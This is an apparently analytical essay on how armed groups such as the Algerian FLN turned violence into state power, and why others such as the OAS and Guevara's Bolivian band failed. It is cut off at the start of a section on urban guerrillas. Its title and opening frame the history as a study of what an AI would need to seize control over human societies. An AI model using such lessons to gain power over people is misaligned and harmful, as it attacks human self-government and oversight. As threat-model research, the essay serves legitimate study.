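# Armed groups that turned violence into territorial or state power, and what an AI would need to do the same

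## Hurting a government and replacing it

An insurgency is an organised armed campaign to overthrow a government or take territory from it. Some insurgencies have ended with the rebels running a country. The National Liberation Front took power in Algeria in 1962, the Taliban in Afghanistan in 1996 and again in 2021, and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham in Syria at the end of 2024. All three groups had a history of attacking civilians.

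Killing civilians does not by itself bring a group closer to governing, however many die. Al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001. *Forum 27 (2021) on Max Abrahms. Rules for Rebels* (Wirtz, Crenshaw and Cronin, 2021) lists fairly definite demands from al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, including the withdrawal of American forces from the Persian Gulf and an end to American support for Israel. The United States invaded Afghanistan within a month of the attacks, and hardly anyone cared about bin Laden's demands except a few analysts who hoped they might help locate him.

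Groups that rely mainly on terrorism rarely get what they demand, which raises the question of what the movements that won states had besides violence. The same question comes up in discussions of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human societies against the will of the people in them, because a system could be able to do enormous damage without governing anyone.

### Tactics and outcomes

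Terrorism, in the narrow sense used here, is deliberate, indiscriminate violence against civilians meant to influence a wider audience, usually a government. *Do Terrorists Win?* (Fortna 2013) uses nearly the same definition to compare rebel groups in civil wars. Its example is an attack on shoppers in a public market that is meant to influence the government.

Fortna limits the definition to "indiscriminate" violence because almost all rebel groups kill civilians in some way, most often to punish people who help the other side. If she included that kind of killing, nearly every rebel group would count as terrorist. Oddly, her definition excludes the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, which terrorised whole districts, but includes the FMLN, the left-wing rebel coalition in El Salvador.

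Guerrilla warfare consists of hit-and-run attacks by a weaker force, mainly on soldiers, police and officials. In conventional war, organised armies fight openly for ground, usually across front lines. An insurgency is the whole campaign, which can use any mix of these tactics. During their insurgency in Sri Lanka, the Tamil Tigers bombed civilians in the capital, ambushed patrols and held front lines against the army. The mix also changes over time. In the forum on Abrahms's book, Crenshaw cites research in which groups choose their targets more precisely as they grow stronger.

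Confusing guerrilla attacks on armies with attacks on civilians can mislead militants as well as academics. Bin Laden took the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan as evidence that attacks on American civilians would drive the United States out of the Middle East, but Afghan guerrillas had beaten the Soviet Union by fighting its army.

Some scholars define terrorism by who does it. De la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca (2011) call this the "actor sense" of the word, which covers underground groups with no territory, and distinguish it from the "action sense", which covers a type of violence. Their later book, *Underground Violence*, starts from the fact that a hidden bomb requires no control of the place where it explodes. A note on the book from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) adds that groups with territory can choose their tactics, while clandestine groups are limited to those that secrecy allows.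 That description seems right, but using it to define terrorism would make it impossible by definition for a terrorist group to hold territory, whereas the action sense leaves open whether one can.

This section also distinguishes three outcomes. A concession is a policy change that a government makes under pressure while staying in power. Territorial control is the ability to keep the opponent's forces out of an area and enforce one's own orders there. Claiming an area is much easier, and *The territorial contours of terrorism* (2020) treats claims and effective control as separate measures. Outright victory means the group defeats or replaces the government it was fighting.

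Fortna ranks outcomes for rebels in five steps: government victory, a rebellion that fizzles out, continuing war, a negotiated agreement, and rebel victory. The scale leaves out territorial control, which is a large omission when the question is who ends up governing. While the fighting lasts, a group that taxes and polices a third of the country gets the same score as a group hiding in cellars.

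Colonies also blur the distinction between hurting a government and replacing it. When a colonial power withdraws, its government has made a concession but stays in office at home, while the rebels gain an entire state. Algeria is the standard example both of this and of terrorism succeeding.

### The power to hurt and the power to hold

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), gives the classic account of why hurting people is different from defeating them. An attacker can use force to seize a town, expel an army or lock people up. An attacker can also use force to hurt people, but this gains nothing directly and helps the attacker only if somebody changes their behaviour to make the pain stop. Schelling therefore calls the power to hurt a form of bargaining power, though a vicious one.

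An attacker can use violence to bargain only if the victims expect more pain to come, know what the attacker wants, and believe that giving in will end the pain. Giving in must also harm them less than holding out.

The market bombing looks weak on each of these counts. Afterward the police return, the stalls reopen, and the bombers control no more ground than before. All they have gained is a threat, which helps them only if the government would rather make concessions than face more bombs. Fortna argues that the method itself makes a deal harder, since people who kill shoppers at random seem unlikely to keep a promise to stop. The size of the demand matters at least as much. A government may release prisoners or pull troops out of a distant province to end a bombing campaign, but rulers who live in the country and would lose everything if they lost office have little reason to give it up.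 On Schelling's logic, then, the power to hurt should win concessions more often than it wins control of a state.

Hurting a government can still achieve a good deal. Schelling's example is Palestine in the late 1940s, where the British had a home country they could withdraw to. Jewish armed groups could not expel them but could cause enough fear and frustration to influence a British decision in the end.

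Schelling also writes that "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration," and governing people requires a great deal of it. Farmers have to hand over part of the harvest and clerks have to turn up for work. Conquerors have therefore used the power to hurt as well, usually after winning. Schelling retells Xenophon's story of Seuthes, a Thracian ruler (Schelling mistakes him for a Persian), who burned a set of villages and then sent prisoners into the hills to tell the people there to come down, settle in their houses and submit, or lose the other villages and the crops too. Because his soldiers already held the plain, they could carry out the threat and could also leave alone anyone who complied, which a bomber who slips away after the explosion cannot offer.

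### What has to accompany the violence

A complement is a condition that helps turn violence into lasting control. Five complements appear repeatedly in accounts of successful insurgencies.

- Mass support supplies recruits and silence. "Without the community we were irrelevant," one IRA member recalled, in a passage quoted by Kalyvas (2006), in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*. The committed part can be small. Kalyvas cites a study of seven insurgencies between 1940 and 1962 in which strong supporters of both sides together averaged 7 percent of the population. From everyone else, the minimum a group needs is that they do not inform.
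- Territorial control supplies revenue and bases. A group that can keep the army out can tax, conscript and train in the open.
- Administration, meaning courts, taxes, policing and services, supplies obedience. It does not need affection. Greek Communist rebels kidnapped the BBC correspondent Kenneth Matthews in 1948, and he came back describing simple but effective rebel government across a large area. He doubted that more than 1 percent of the people there really favoured it.
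- A sponsor, an outside state, supplies weapons, money and shelter. South Africa financed the RENAMO rebels in Mozambique, for example. Shelter often takes the form of a sanctuary, a place across a border where fighters can regroup without coming under attack.
- A weak opponent is one that stops fighting, or hardly starts. In parts of colonial Angola the Portuguese had so few officials that they could not keep more than casual control of their districts. A government with a large army can also be weak in this sense, if it decides that the territory is no longer worth the cost.

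Some of these can substitute for one another. Money from a sponsor can replace taxes, and a sanctuary abroad can partly replace a base at home.

Without them a group may still survive for decades. Kalyvas reports that in 1993 MI5, the British domestic intelligence service, was spending 44 percent of its budget on the IRA, which had about 600 fighters and lived on an estimated five million pounds. The IRA drew this large response with few resources, but it did not replace the British government.

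Of the five, territory has the most direct statistical backing. In three quantitative analyses, de la Calle, Foley and Sánchez-Cuenca (2011) found that control of territory, not the choice of targets, was the main variable explaining the success of violent groups. But strong groups are better at both taking territory and winning, so some of the apparent effect of territory may be due to strength.

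### Control produces collaboration

Kalyvas argues that rebels gain popular support because they control an area at least as often as they gain control because people support them. The second explanation is the usual account of insurgency.

He begins by separating what people prefer from what they do. In Hiep Hoa, in South Vietnam, a rice farmer might attend a Communist rally at midnight, then send his children to the government school in the morning and vote while the government's hamlet chief watched. The local Vietcong could report that 90 percent of villagers supported the revolution, while the village chief could report that over 95 percent had voted, almost all for anti-Communists. We can't tell much from either figure about what the farmer wanted.

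Kalyvas hypothesizes that the more control an armed actor has over an area, the more civilians there will collaborate with it. In the sequence he describes, rebels take a village, by force or with local help, and collaboration with them rises. The army then drives them out, and the villagers shift to collaborating with the army, even if they still prefer the rebels. If the army stays long enough, their preferences may change as well.

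Punta Dumalag, a village in the Davao area of the Philippines, followed roughly this course. Communist organisers set up there in the late 1970s, a clandestine committee acted as a shadow government, and most villagers took some part in the insurgency. In early 1988 an anti-communist vigilante movement called Alsa Masa took over. When the writer Gregg Jones visited a few months later, the most committed villagers had fled, but most of the others had stayed and professed loyalty to Alsa Masa.

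Fear explains only part of this. Whoever controls a village can also protect its people from the other side's reprisals, watch who talks to whom, and provide services. Young men join the only army nearby, and their families then have a son to feed and hide. The violence that helps establish control is also mostly selective. If rebels shoot informers, a villager can stay alive by keeping quiet, and Schelling said a threat must offer this kind of choice. Bombing a market gives people no reason to obey, because obeying would not protect them.

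Kalyvas calls much of his supporting evidence anecdotal, and Punta Dumalag allows other readings because the people most loyal to the Communists had left, so the population Jones saw was partly different. The systematic test in Kalyvas's book draws mainly on areas of Greece during the Second World War and the civil war after it. Kalyvas also grants that local preferences help decide who gains control at the start, and that fear alone will not sustain rule for long. The more modest claim that control and collaboration reinforce each other seems hard to dispute, and it is enough to make a cheering crowd poor evidence of why the rebels won.

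### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for victory if no group wins without it, and sufficient if every group that has it wins. Most claims about insurgency, such as "no movement can survive without the people", are claims of necessity, and writers often support them by listing famous victories.

A list of only the groups that won can refute the claim that a condition is necessary, since one winner without it is enough. It cannot prove the claim, because even if every winner listed had the condition, the next might not. It also cannot show whether the condition made winning more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups won, nine of them with a foreign sponsor, and a hundred lost. If ninety of the losers also had sponsors, then 9 of 99 sponsored groups won and 1 of 11 unsponsored groups won. Both rates are one in eleven, so sponsorship made no visible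 difference. If only twenty of the losers had sponsors, the rates are 9 in 29 and 1 in 81, and sponsorship looks very important, though the ten winners are the same in both cases. The list cannot even refute the claim that a condition is sufficient, because the evidence against that claim would be groups that had the condition and lost.

Fortna makes a similar criticism of research on terrorism. Almost all the earlier studies looked only at groups that used terrorism, so they could not show whether similar groups did better without it. She acknowledges that her own comparison leaves out the anti-colonial wars, nearly all of which ended in independence, because her data begin after 1989.

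Kalyvas criticizes writers who attribute defeats to a lack of popular support and victories to an abundance of it. If the only evidence of support is the victory itself, support will always appear necessary for victory. The evidence has to come from before the outcome, or at least from a source other than the outcome.

Some combination of the five complements may also be sufficient even if none is sufficient alone, or one may substitute for another. Comparing similar places helps test this. In Mozambique the government moved peasants into new villages, which they hated. Thousands joined RENAMO, which let them destroy the villages, but they joined only once it could keep the army out. In Tanzania, according to Kalyvas, peasants disliked their new villages just as strongly, but no armed group challenged the state and no insurgency followed. The two countries differed in other ways, including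 South African money, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains the outcome. It does show that resentment of the villages was not sufficient for an insurgency, which a study of Mozambique alone could easily have missed.

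## Algeria, 1954–1962: the FLN, the French army and the OAS

By the end of 1959 the French army had destroyed many of the National Liberation Front's (FLN) fighting units inside Algeria and driven others deep into the mountains. The FLN had lost most of its ground in Algeria, but less than three years later it was governing the country. Much of the explanation lies in neighboring countries and in France.

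In 1954 Algeria was legally part of France. Nearly a million Europeans and about nine million Muslims lived there, and the two groups voted separately. *Histoire de la guerre d'Algérie* (Stora, 1993) reports that one European vote counted for as much as seven Muslim votes, and that Muslims held 8 of the 2,000 posts in the governor-general's administration. Whole districts had no roads, town halls or post offices, so the rebels there had little government to displace.

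### From thirty attacks to open war

The FLN began its campaign with about thirty attacks on military and police targets in the early hours of 1 November 1954. Seven people died. According to HistoryNet, the FLN started with around 500 fighters and 1,200 helpers, against 60,000 French troops; Stora puts the number of troops at 54,000. The police broke up the Algiers network within two weeks, and by mid-March 1955 three of the six leaders inside the country were dead or in prison.

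The French government then helped the FLN by banning its main competitor, the MTLD, which was the largest independence party, and arresting several hundred MTLD members. The party's leader, Messali Hadj, had not organised the attacks; the FLN's founders were younger activists who had broken away from him. Messali's followers now had to hide, and the FLN recruited those who reached the mountains. It also took over the party's old stocks of weapons.

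On 20 August 1955 the FLN launched a much bloodier attack. Around midday, several thousand peasants and a few uniformed FLN soldiers entered about thirty towns and villages near the port of Philippeville, in the Constantine region, and killed Europeans and some Muslims with axes, billhooks and knives. Country Studies' *Philippeville* describes this as a break with earlier policy, under which the FLN attacked only military and government targets. The regional commander, Zighoud Youcef, had decided to escalate the war drastically. The army and settler militias then killed far more people than the rebels had.

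The death tolls are still disputed. Stora gives 123 dead in the rising, 71 of them European. The Académie des sciences d'outre-mer's *20 août 1955* counts 222 (133 settlers, 53 soldiers and police, and 36 Muslims). For the reprisals, the official French figure was 1,273 dead and the FLN's 12,000. *20 août 1955* rejects the FLN's figure and says that the army killed about 700 people on the day and that civilians killed more than 2,000 in the days after. It is hardly neutral, since it calls the crowds obviously drugged, but even its total is more than twice the official one.

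### How reprisals produced recruits

Provocation depends on the state's difficulty in telling rebels from bystanders. If soldiers could find the killers and punish only them, everyone else would have a good reason to stay out of the fight. After Philippeville, a militia might kill a Muslim villager whether or not he had helped the FLN, so neutrality no longer protected him, while the FLN at least offered him a weapon and allies. Kalyvas's argument that selective violence deters people more effectively than indiscriminate violence applies to governments as much as to rebels, and it suggests that the reprisals hurt the French.

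The political effects came quickly. Jacques Soustelle, the governor-general, had arrived that year as a reformer, but the sight of mutilated European bodies shook him badly, and he gave the army a free hand. Paris recalled 60,000 reservists. In September, 61 Muslim elected representatives publicly opposed Soustelle's policy of integrating Algeria more closely with France. Ferhat Abbas, a prominent moderate, took his party into the FLN by the end of the year, although the rebels had murdered his nephew on 20 August. According to *Battle of Philippeville*, Zighoud had intended to divide the two communities in this way. By the end of 1956 the FLN had tens of thousands of fighters. According to Stora, French repression drove thousands of young Algerians to join.

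It is hard to say how much of this growth Philippeville caused. Morocco and Tunisia won their independence from France over the following seven months, which must have made Algerian independence look more attainable. The method also needed conditions that Zighoud did not create. Muslims already had reason to resent French rule, the army was willing to punish people more or less at random, and recruits had mountains to run to. Without the mountains, the reprisals might only have terrified the population.

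### The counter-state and its rivals

In August 1956 sixteen delegates met in the Soummam valley, in the mountains of Kabylia, and gave the FLN a rough constitution. They divided Algeria into six military provinces called *wilayas*, with zones, regions and sectors beneath them, and set up a regular hierarchy of units and ranks. They also agreed that politicians should outrank soldiers and that leaders inside Algeria should outrank those abroad. Stora describes the result as an emerging "counter-state".

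It is less clear what this meant in a village. Tribune's *The Long Legacy of Algeria's War* (2021) describes a shadow state that provided health care, welfare and schooling to subsistence farmers. These services may have been limited, because Stora writes that the medics of FLN units did not always have medicine for their own wounded. He also writes that a company of up to 100 men moved constantly around its district, partly so that villagers would see it often enough to stay impressed by its strength.

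The taxes are better documented, at least in France, where several hundred thousand Algerians worked. In 1961, according to Stora, 150,000 of them paid the FLN 30 francs each. His annual total implies that they paid this every month, which comes to 54 million francs for the year. The contributors were at least a third of all Algerians in France, even though the FLN was illegal there. Some gave willingly and others because collectors threatened them. Over the whole war, Algerian nationalists raised about 400 million francs this way and spent it on weapons, diplomacy, and support for the families of prisoners and the dead.

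Messali's followers also collected money, through a rival organisation, the Algerian National Movement (MNA). The two groups hardly differed over what an independent Algeria should look like, but they fought over which of them would represent it. In May 1957 the FLN massacred 374 villagers at Melouza, whom it suspected of supporting Messali. The war between the two groups killed about 4,000 people in France and 6,000 in Algeria.

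The FLN won its war with the rival MNA. One of its conditions for a ceasefire was recognition as the only organisation that could negotiate for Algerians, and by the time the French were ready to talk, they had no serious alternative. But the violence also drove people to the French side. After the Melouza massacre, MNA fighters under Mohammed Bellounis joined the French army.

A report to the United Nations in 1962 estimated that 263,000 Muslims had served in French auxiliary units or self-defence groups. Stora puts the FLN's army at about 60,000 in its best years, 1956 and 1957, and HistoryNet puts its peak at 30,000 to 40,000. These figures aren't quite comparable, since the first covers the whole war, but they show that the Muslim population was not united in fighting for the FLN. Auxiliaries joined for wages, for protection or out of anger at local commanders, and some were captured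 or disillusioned rebels. The FLN was enormously popular in 1962, as Stora says, but it had already won the war by then.

### The Battle of Algiers

The FLN began its attacks in Algiers in March 1956, and by autumn bombs were going off in bars where young Europeans gathered. In January 1957 it made the city its main front. Bombs exploded at two stadiums, and on 26 January two more went off within minutes of each other in a bar and a café in the city centre. On 28 January the FLN called an eight-day general strike to coincide with a debate at the United Nations.

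Robert Lacoste, the minister in charge of Algeria, had already given General Jacques Massu 8,000 paratroopers and police powers over Algiers. The paratroopers broke the strike, sealed off Muslim districts with barbed wire, arrested huge numbers of people and tortured suspects for names. The FLN's Algiers organisation had about 5,000 members at the start. It carried out 112 attacks in January, 39 in February and 29 in March. The bombing resumed in June, when an attack on a casino dance hall killed 8 people and wounded 92. On 24 September the French caught Yacef Saadi, who ran the network, and the campaign soon ended. Paul Teitgen, the secretary-general of the Algiers police, resigned in protest that month and said that 3,024 people had disappeared.

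The defeat damaged the FLN beyond Algiers. Larbi Ben M'Hidi, one of its founders, died in French custody. The FLN's central command fled the capital, and the leadership settled abroad, contrary to what the Soummam delegates had agreed a year earlier.

People have long disagreed about whether the bombing helped the FLN anyway. Those who think it did point to its effect on France. Massu's methods caused a scandal that lasted for years. Conscripts published accounts of torture, a general asked to be relieved of his command, and in January 1958 Henri Alleg's book *La Question* described torture in detail to a large French public. The strike kept Algeria in the news during the UN debate. In 1957 the United Nations asked France for a "peaceful, democratic and just" solution.

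The FLN could probably have gained much of this publicity with smaller losses. The United Nations had already put Algeria on its agenda in September 1955, more than a year before Massu's paratroopers entered the city. French officials had reported routine torture to Soustelle in March 1955, well before the bombings, but the bombs gave the army a reason to use it on a whole city in view of the press. The torture also did much more than the bombs to turn French opinion. If the government had answered with ordinary policing, the FLN might have lost its network and gained only a reputation for killing teenagers in cafés.

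The bombing also made the settlers adore the paratroopers and despise the politicians, which the FLN is unlikely to have planned. In May 1958 the settlers and paratroopers together brought down the French government. That brought Charles de Gaulle to power, and as president he eventually accepted Algerian independence. It is a stretch to call this a success of the bombing, since both groups wanted to keep Algeria French.

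### The border fences and the Challe offensive

The FLN depended heavily on Morocco and Tunisia. Recruits crossed the border to train and came back armed, and Stora attributes the FLN's military successes of 1956 and 1957 essentially to weapons from the two countries. Many of the weapons originally came from further away. In January 1958 the French navy seized a Yugoslav freighter carrying 148 tons of Czechoslovak arms to FLN camps in Morocco.

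In 1957 the French defence minister, André Morice, ordered electrified and mined barbed-wire barriers built behind both frontiers. Fighters could still cut through, but any break in the current showed French troops where to go. In the first five months of 1958 the FLN lost about 2,400 men trying to cross from Tunisia, and the French lost 279. The FLN now had two armies that could barely reach each other: the guerrillas of the *wilayas*, who were running short of ammunition, and a growing force in the border camps under Colonel Houari Boumediene.

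General Maurice Challe took command of France's half a million men in Algeria at the end of 1958. Earlier commanders had spread their troops thinly across the country. Challe kept those garrisons but concentrated mobile forces on one region at a time, with small units tracking the guerrillas between sweeps. He sent more than 20,000 men into Kabylia in July 1959. The FLN's companies broke up into small, hungry groups. French intelligence had also tricked FLN commanders into suspecting traitors in their ranks, and the resulting purges weakened their units further.

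Besides patrolling villages, the army moved more than two million peasants out of them and into camps. By 1960 it had displaced half the rural population. The peasants in the camps could no longer feed the FLN, whatever they thought of it. In 1960 the commanders of *wilaya* 4, the province around Algiers, tried to negotiate a separate ceasefire with President Charles de Gaulle. *Les wilayas dans la crise du FLN de l'été 1962* (Mohand Amer, 2014) lists the Challe offensive among their reasons, along with the purges and bad relations with the FLN's leadership abroad.

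Many historians have therefore described the war as a military defeat but a political victory for the FLN. The British historian Michael Brett objected to that contrast at a conference in 1984, according to the International Communist League's newspaper. There is good reason to share his doubts, because the French were holding Algeria with half a million soldiers, including a large share of a generation of conscripts, and Challe's results gave no sign that they could leave. Small FLN groups survived in the mountains and an intact FLN army waited across the border, so the French could control the territory only for as long as they were willing to sustain that deployment.

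### Pressure from abroad and the crisis in France

The FLN worked hard to build diplomatic pressure on France. It sent representatives to the Bandung conference of Asian and African states in April 1955, and from 1956 it opened missions in Eastern and Western Europe, New York, China, India and Latin America. In September 1958 it formed a Provisional Government of the Algerian Republic in exile, which gave friendly states a government to deal with.

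Matthew Connelly's *A Diplomatic Revolution* (2002) is the main study of this campaign. According to Clancy-Smith's review, *The End of Empire and the Transnational System* (2012), Connelly builds the book around paradoxes. During the war, France's bargaining power fell as its military strength grew, and its insistence that Algeria was a purely domestic matter drew in more outsiders. Connelly treats international visibility as a "weapon of the weak" that came to rival guerrilla warfare.

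The FLN gained politically from the French bombing of Sakiet-Sidi-Youssef, a village in Tunisia. On 8 February 1958 French aircraft pursued an FLN column across the border and bombed the village, killing 69 civilians. France's attempt to deal with the FLN's Tunisian sanctuary by force turned a military problem into a diplomatic one. France had to accept mediation with Tunisia by Britain and the United States, which were already arming the Tunisian army. In April the French parliament brought down the government of Félix Gaillard, who seemed to have given in to his allies.

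France had been without a government for weeks when, on 13 May 1958, settlers stormed the government building in Algiers with the help of paratroopers. The generals demanded that de Gaulle return to power, and parliament voted him in on 1 June under the threat of a military landing in France. By Stora's count, the Algerian war brought down six prime ministers and the Fourth Republic.

The officers and settlers expected de Gaulle to keep Algeria French. He gave Challe what he needed for the offensive, but on 16 September 1959, while it was succeeding, he offered Algerians a vote on their future. Historians disagree about why. Irwin Wall, in a book from the University of California Press, argues that the outcome depended mainly on French relations with Washington, NATO and the United Nations, and much less on the fighting. Julian Jackson, de Gaulle's biographer, plays down his control over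 events. In a passage quoted by Éduscol, a French education ministry site, Jackson credits de Gaulle less with granting independence than with convincing the public that he was in control of the process.

These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Diplomatic pressure alone seldom makes a state give up what it considers its own territory, and the FLN would have had little to argue at the United Nations if the war had ended in 1957. The fighting kept Algeria's status in dispute and tied down the French army. Foreign pressure and domestic exhaustion then made leaving less of a burden for France than continuing to contain a beaten enemy. In this sense France was a weak opponent despite its overwhelmingly strong army. The French, like the British in Palestine, could also withdraw to their own country, which is one reason to be cautious about datasets that leave out anticolonial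 wars.

### Évian and the race for Algiers

FLN delegates secretly met an envoy of France's governing Socialist party in 1956. Talks with French officials at Melun, near Paris, failed in June 1960, and large demonstrations for independence followed in Algiers and other cities that December. The two sides met again in Lucerne in February 1961 and, after another year of on-and-off negotiation, signed the Évian Accords on 18 March 1962. The ceasefire began the next day. According to *Algerian War* (2019), 91 percent of voters in France approved the agreement on 8 April. On 1 July, 99.72 percent of voters in Algeria chose independence. By then it was clear that the French were leaving and the FLN was taking over, so the Algerian result is a poor measure of how many people had supported the FLN during the war.

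Stora estimates that hundreds of thousands of Algerians died. Algerian governments have long given a figure of one and a half million, far above most historians' estimates. The French army lost about 23,000 men.

The FLN had won a state but had not settled which part of the FLN would run it. The provisional government under Benyoucef Ben Khedda had negotiated the peace, but the accords gave official authority during the transition to a separate executive. The *wilayas* had done most of the fighting inside the country. Ahmed Ben Bella, an FLN founder imprisoned in France since 1956, was released in March 1962 with enormous prestige but no troops. He allied with Boumediene, who had the troops but was much less well known.

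Mohand Amer follows the struggle province by province. Three of the six *wilayas* (provinces) sided with Ben Bella, for different reasons. Most of the men of *wilaya* 5, in the west, were stationed in Morocco, where Boumediene's border army and King Hassan's army left their commander little choice. The leader of the Saharan province needed a protector after years of quarrels with the rest of the movement. On 23 July most of the provisional government accepted the Political Bureau, the leadership Ben Bella had proposed. Two days later the border army occupied Constantine and Bône anyway, with help from *wilaya* 1 and from dissidents in the local *wilaya*. The army's general staff had no seat on the bureau, and the operation put the army back into the contest.

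*Wilaya* 4 seized Algiers from a rival FLN commander on 27 July and claimed a share of political power. The border army crushed it in early September, and Algeria's state news agency counted 1,000 victims. Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Algerian citizens nonviolently intervene to prevent civil war, 1962* records that unarmed civilians stepped in to stop the factions from fighting. The public seems to have been sick of all the factions. Time's *Algeria the One Day War* reported that Ben Bella slipped into the capital dressed as a woman and that barely 500 people came to hear his victory speech.

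The border army won largely because the French had kept it out of the war. The border fences stopped it from relieving the guerrillas but also protected it from the Challe offensive. While it trained and armed in Tunisia and Morocco under one command, *wilaya* 4 lost three successive commanders. After the ceasefire, tens of thousands of latecomers joined the *wilayas*, adding numbers but little else. Algerians called them *marsiens* because they had joined in March. The historian Mohammed Harbi, quoted by Mohand Amer, describes armed cliques marking out territory, requisitioning vehicles and living off the inhabitants.

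The group that ended up in power had an organised army when the French left, though it had neither fought the longest nor stayed closest to the population. Two foreign states had sheltered that army for years. Ben Bella became prime minister in September 1962, and Boumediene overthrew him in 1965.

### The OAS

The Secret Army Organisation (OAS) fought in the same cities during the last year and a half of the war, and it had several of the advantages that people credit for the FLN's success. Hard-line settlers and army officers founded it in February 1961, the month of the Lucerne talks, to keep Algeria French. It had about 3,000 members, more than the FLN had in 1954. Its leader, Raoul Salan, had commanded the French army in Algeria, and deserters from elite regiments ran its death squads. Most settlers sympathised with it or at least did not inform on it.

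The OAS was also at least as ruthless as the FLN. Its bomb on the Strasbourg–Paris railway in June 1961 killed 28 people. In some European districts of Algeria, its gunmen shot any Muslim who entered. It destroyed the *barbouzes*, a clandestine force of de Gaulle's supporters sent to Algiers to fight it. Chemins de mémoire's *1962* lists OAS attacks in Paris, Toulouse and Algiers within a few weeks of early 1962. In May and June of that year, the OAS killed hundreds of Algerians in Oran. None of this stopped France from signing the peace and carrying it out on schedule.

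The OAS had mass support, but only among the Europeans, who were about a tenth of the population. In mainland France, where its fate depended on voters, its bombings provoked street protests against it. The FLN did not have the support of all Muslims, but it could recruit, tax and hide among nine million people spread over an enormous country.

The OAS held only a few urban neighbourhoods. In March 1962 it tried to hold Bab el Oued, a working-class European district of Algiers, against the French army. The army surrounded and searched the district, and broke the OAS's hold within two weeks. When the FLN lost the Muslim quarters of Algiers to the same army in 1957, it still had the mountains and its camps across the border. Spain gave some OAS leaders refuge, but no neighbouring state would let the OAS train an army on its soil.

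The OAS also had no administration of its own, and settlers relied on the French state for schools, electricity and pensions. The FLN could gradually draw villagers away from a government that had done little for them, but every French office that closed left the OAS's supporters worse off.

The OAS's demand was also harder to meet than the FLN's. France could satisfy the FLN by withdrawing, which it had to do only once, but satisfying the OAS meant keeping several hundred thousand soldiers in Algeria for as long as most Algerians wanted independence. No bombing campaign could make that less of a burden than withdrawal. In April 1961, Salan, Challe and two other generals had tried to take the decision from de Gaulle by seizing Algiers. The putsch collapsed within days because most of the army, especially the conscripts, would not follow them.

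In the spring of 1962 the OAS murdered Muslims in the streets, apparently hoping to provoke the FLN into retaliating so that the army would have to go back to war to protect the settlers. Zighoud had used a similar strategy at Philippeville, but the FLN mostly kept its men in check, since it only had to wait for independence. Large-scale revenge came after independence, in Oran on 5 July, when Algerian soldiers and civilians killed between 95 and 365 people, most of them Europeans. The French forces in the city largely stood by. France had responded to a massacre of settlers in 1955 by sending 60,000 reservists to Algeria, but by 1962 the government had decided to withdraw, and most of the settlers left too.

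## Latin America and Western Europe, 1956–1990: guerrillas who won and imitators who failed

In December 1956 Fidel Castro landed in eastern Cuba with 81 companions, and within days the army had killed, captured or scattered most of them. In January 1959 his movement took over the country. Many revolutionaries elsewhere concluded that a few dozen determined people could start a revolution almost anywhere. Guerrillas across Latin America tried over the next three decades, but only the Sandinistas, who took power in Nicaragua in 1979, repeated Castro's success.

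### The theory of the small armed band

Ernesto "Che" Guevara, an Argentine doctor who became one of Castro's commanders, drew three lessons from Cuba in his 1960 manual, *Guerrilla Warfare*: popular forces can defeat an army, an insurrection can itself create missing conditions for revolution, and in underdeveloped America the place to fight is the countryside. The second claim was the most controversial, because the region's Communist parties mostly held that revolution had to wait for a large, organised working class.

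Régis Debray, a young French philosopher who had talked at length with Castro, developed the idea in *Revolution in the Revolution?* (1967). The idea became known as *foco* theory, from the Spanish word for a focus or source. In this theory, a small band settles in remote country and ambushes patrols, which shows peasants that the army can lose. The army takes revenge on villages, more people join the guerrillas, and the band grows into an army of its own. Debray compared the band to a small motor that starts the large motor of the masses.

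In a later essay, Guevara (1963) repeated that insurrection can create the conditions for revolution, but he also listed the support of peasants and workers among the prerequisites without which guerrilla warfare "is not possible." These claims are in tension, though perhaps he meant that a band can turn quiet sympathy into active help. If so, the guerrillas need to find out beforehand whether the sympathy exists.

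Guevara also widened the theory. In 1960 he wrote mainly about Caribbean-style dictatorships and warned against starting a guerrilla war where the government had some claim to have been elected. By 1963 he was suggesting that revolution was possible even under nominally democratic governments.

Cuba doesn't fit the theory very well. Fulgencio Batista had seized power in a coup in 1952, and much of the country opposed him before Castro had any guerrillas. Batista tried to revive his old alliance with the unions, but Verso Books' *Prologue to the Cuban Revolution, Pt. III* describes how the members did not follow their leader into it. In 1955 sugar workers held a national strike against that leader's instructions. A middle-class opponent of Batista, quoted in The New York Review of Books, recalled that teachers, businessmen and industrialists all over the island were furious at the destruction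 of the constitution. An underground organisation in the cities sent Castro recruits, money and weapons, and his band gave this existing opposition an army.

### Bolivia, 1967

Guevara entered Bolivia secretly in November 1966 and set up a base in the thinly populated southeast. He had about fifty fighters, many of them Cuban, and hoped to start a war that would spread to neighbouring countries. The fighting began in March 1967. The guerrillas won their first ambushes, as the theory required, but Guevara complained in his diary month after month that no peasants were joining.

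One reason was that Bolivia had already had a revolution. *No Other Way Out* (2001), by the sociologist Jeff Goodwin, lists the 1952 revolution among 18 major social revolutions between 1789 and 1989. The revolutionary government had given many peasants land, so Guevara was promising land reform to people who had already seen it. President René Barrientos, an air force general, spoke Quechua and had a pact with the peasant unions. Guevara's men studied Quechua too, but most of the people near their base spoke Guaraní or Spanish.

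The Bolivian Communist Party refused to help a campaign it did not command. The tin miners had much stronger grievances than the peasants, but they lived in the highlands, hundreds of kilometres from the guerrillas. When soldiers shot miners and their families in June 1967, the guerrillas could not make use of the anger that followed.

Helping the band was also dangerous. Its fifty men were always moving and could not protect a farmer after they left, while the army could come back at any time. Peasants gave the army information, as Kalyvas's account of control and collaboration would predict. One of them led part of the band into an ambush in August. In October, Bolivian soldiers trained by American special forces captured Guevara and shot him the next day.

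Castro's other imitators failed too, which makes it harder for a believer in the theory to blame this failure on a bad choice of place and a quarrel with the Communists. Wickham-Crowley (2013), in *Two "Waves" of Guerrilla-Movement Organizing in Latin America, 1956–1990*, found that the imitators had begun within a year of Castro's victory and that few of their movements outlasted the 1960s. According to Dissent's *The Myth of the Guerrilla*, most of their leaders and volunteers were middle-class intellectuals, and few were peasants.

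### The turn to the cities

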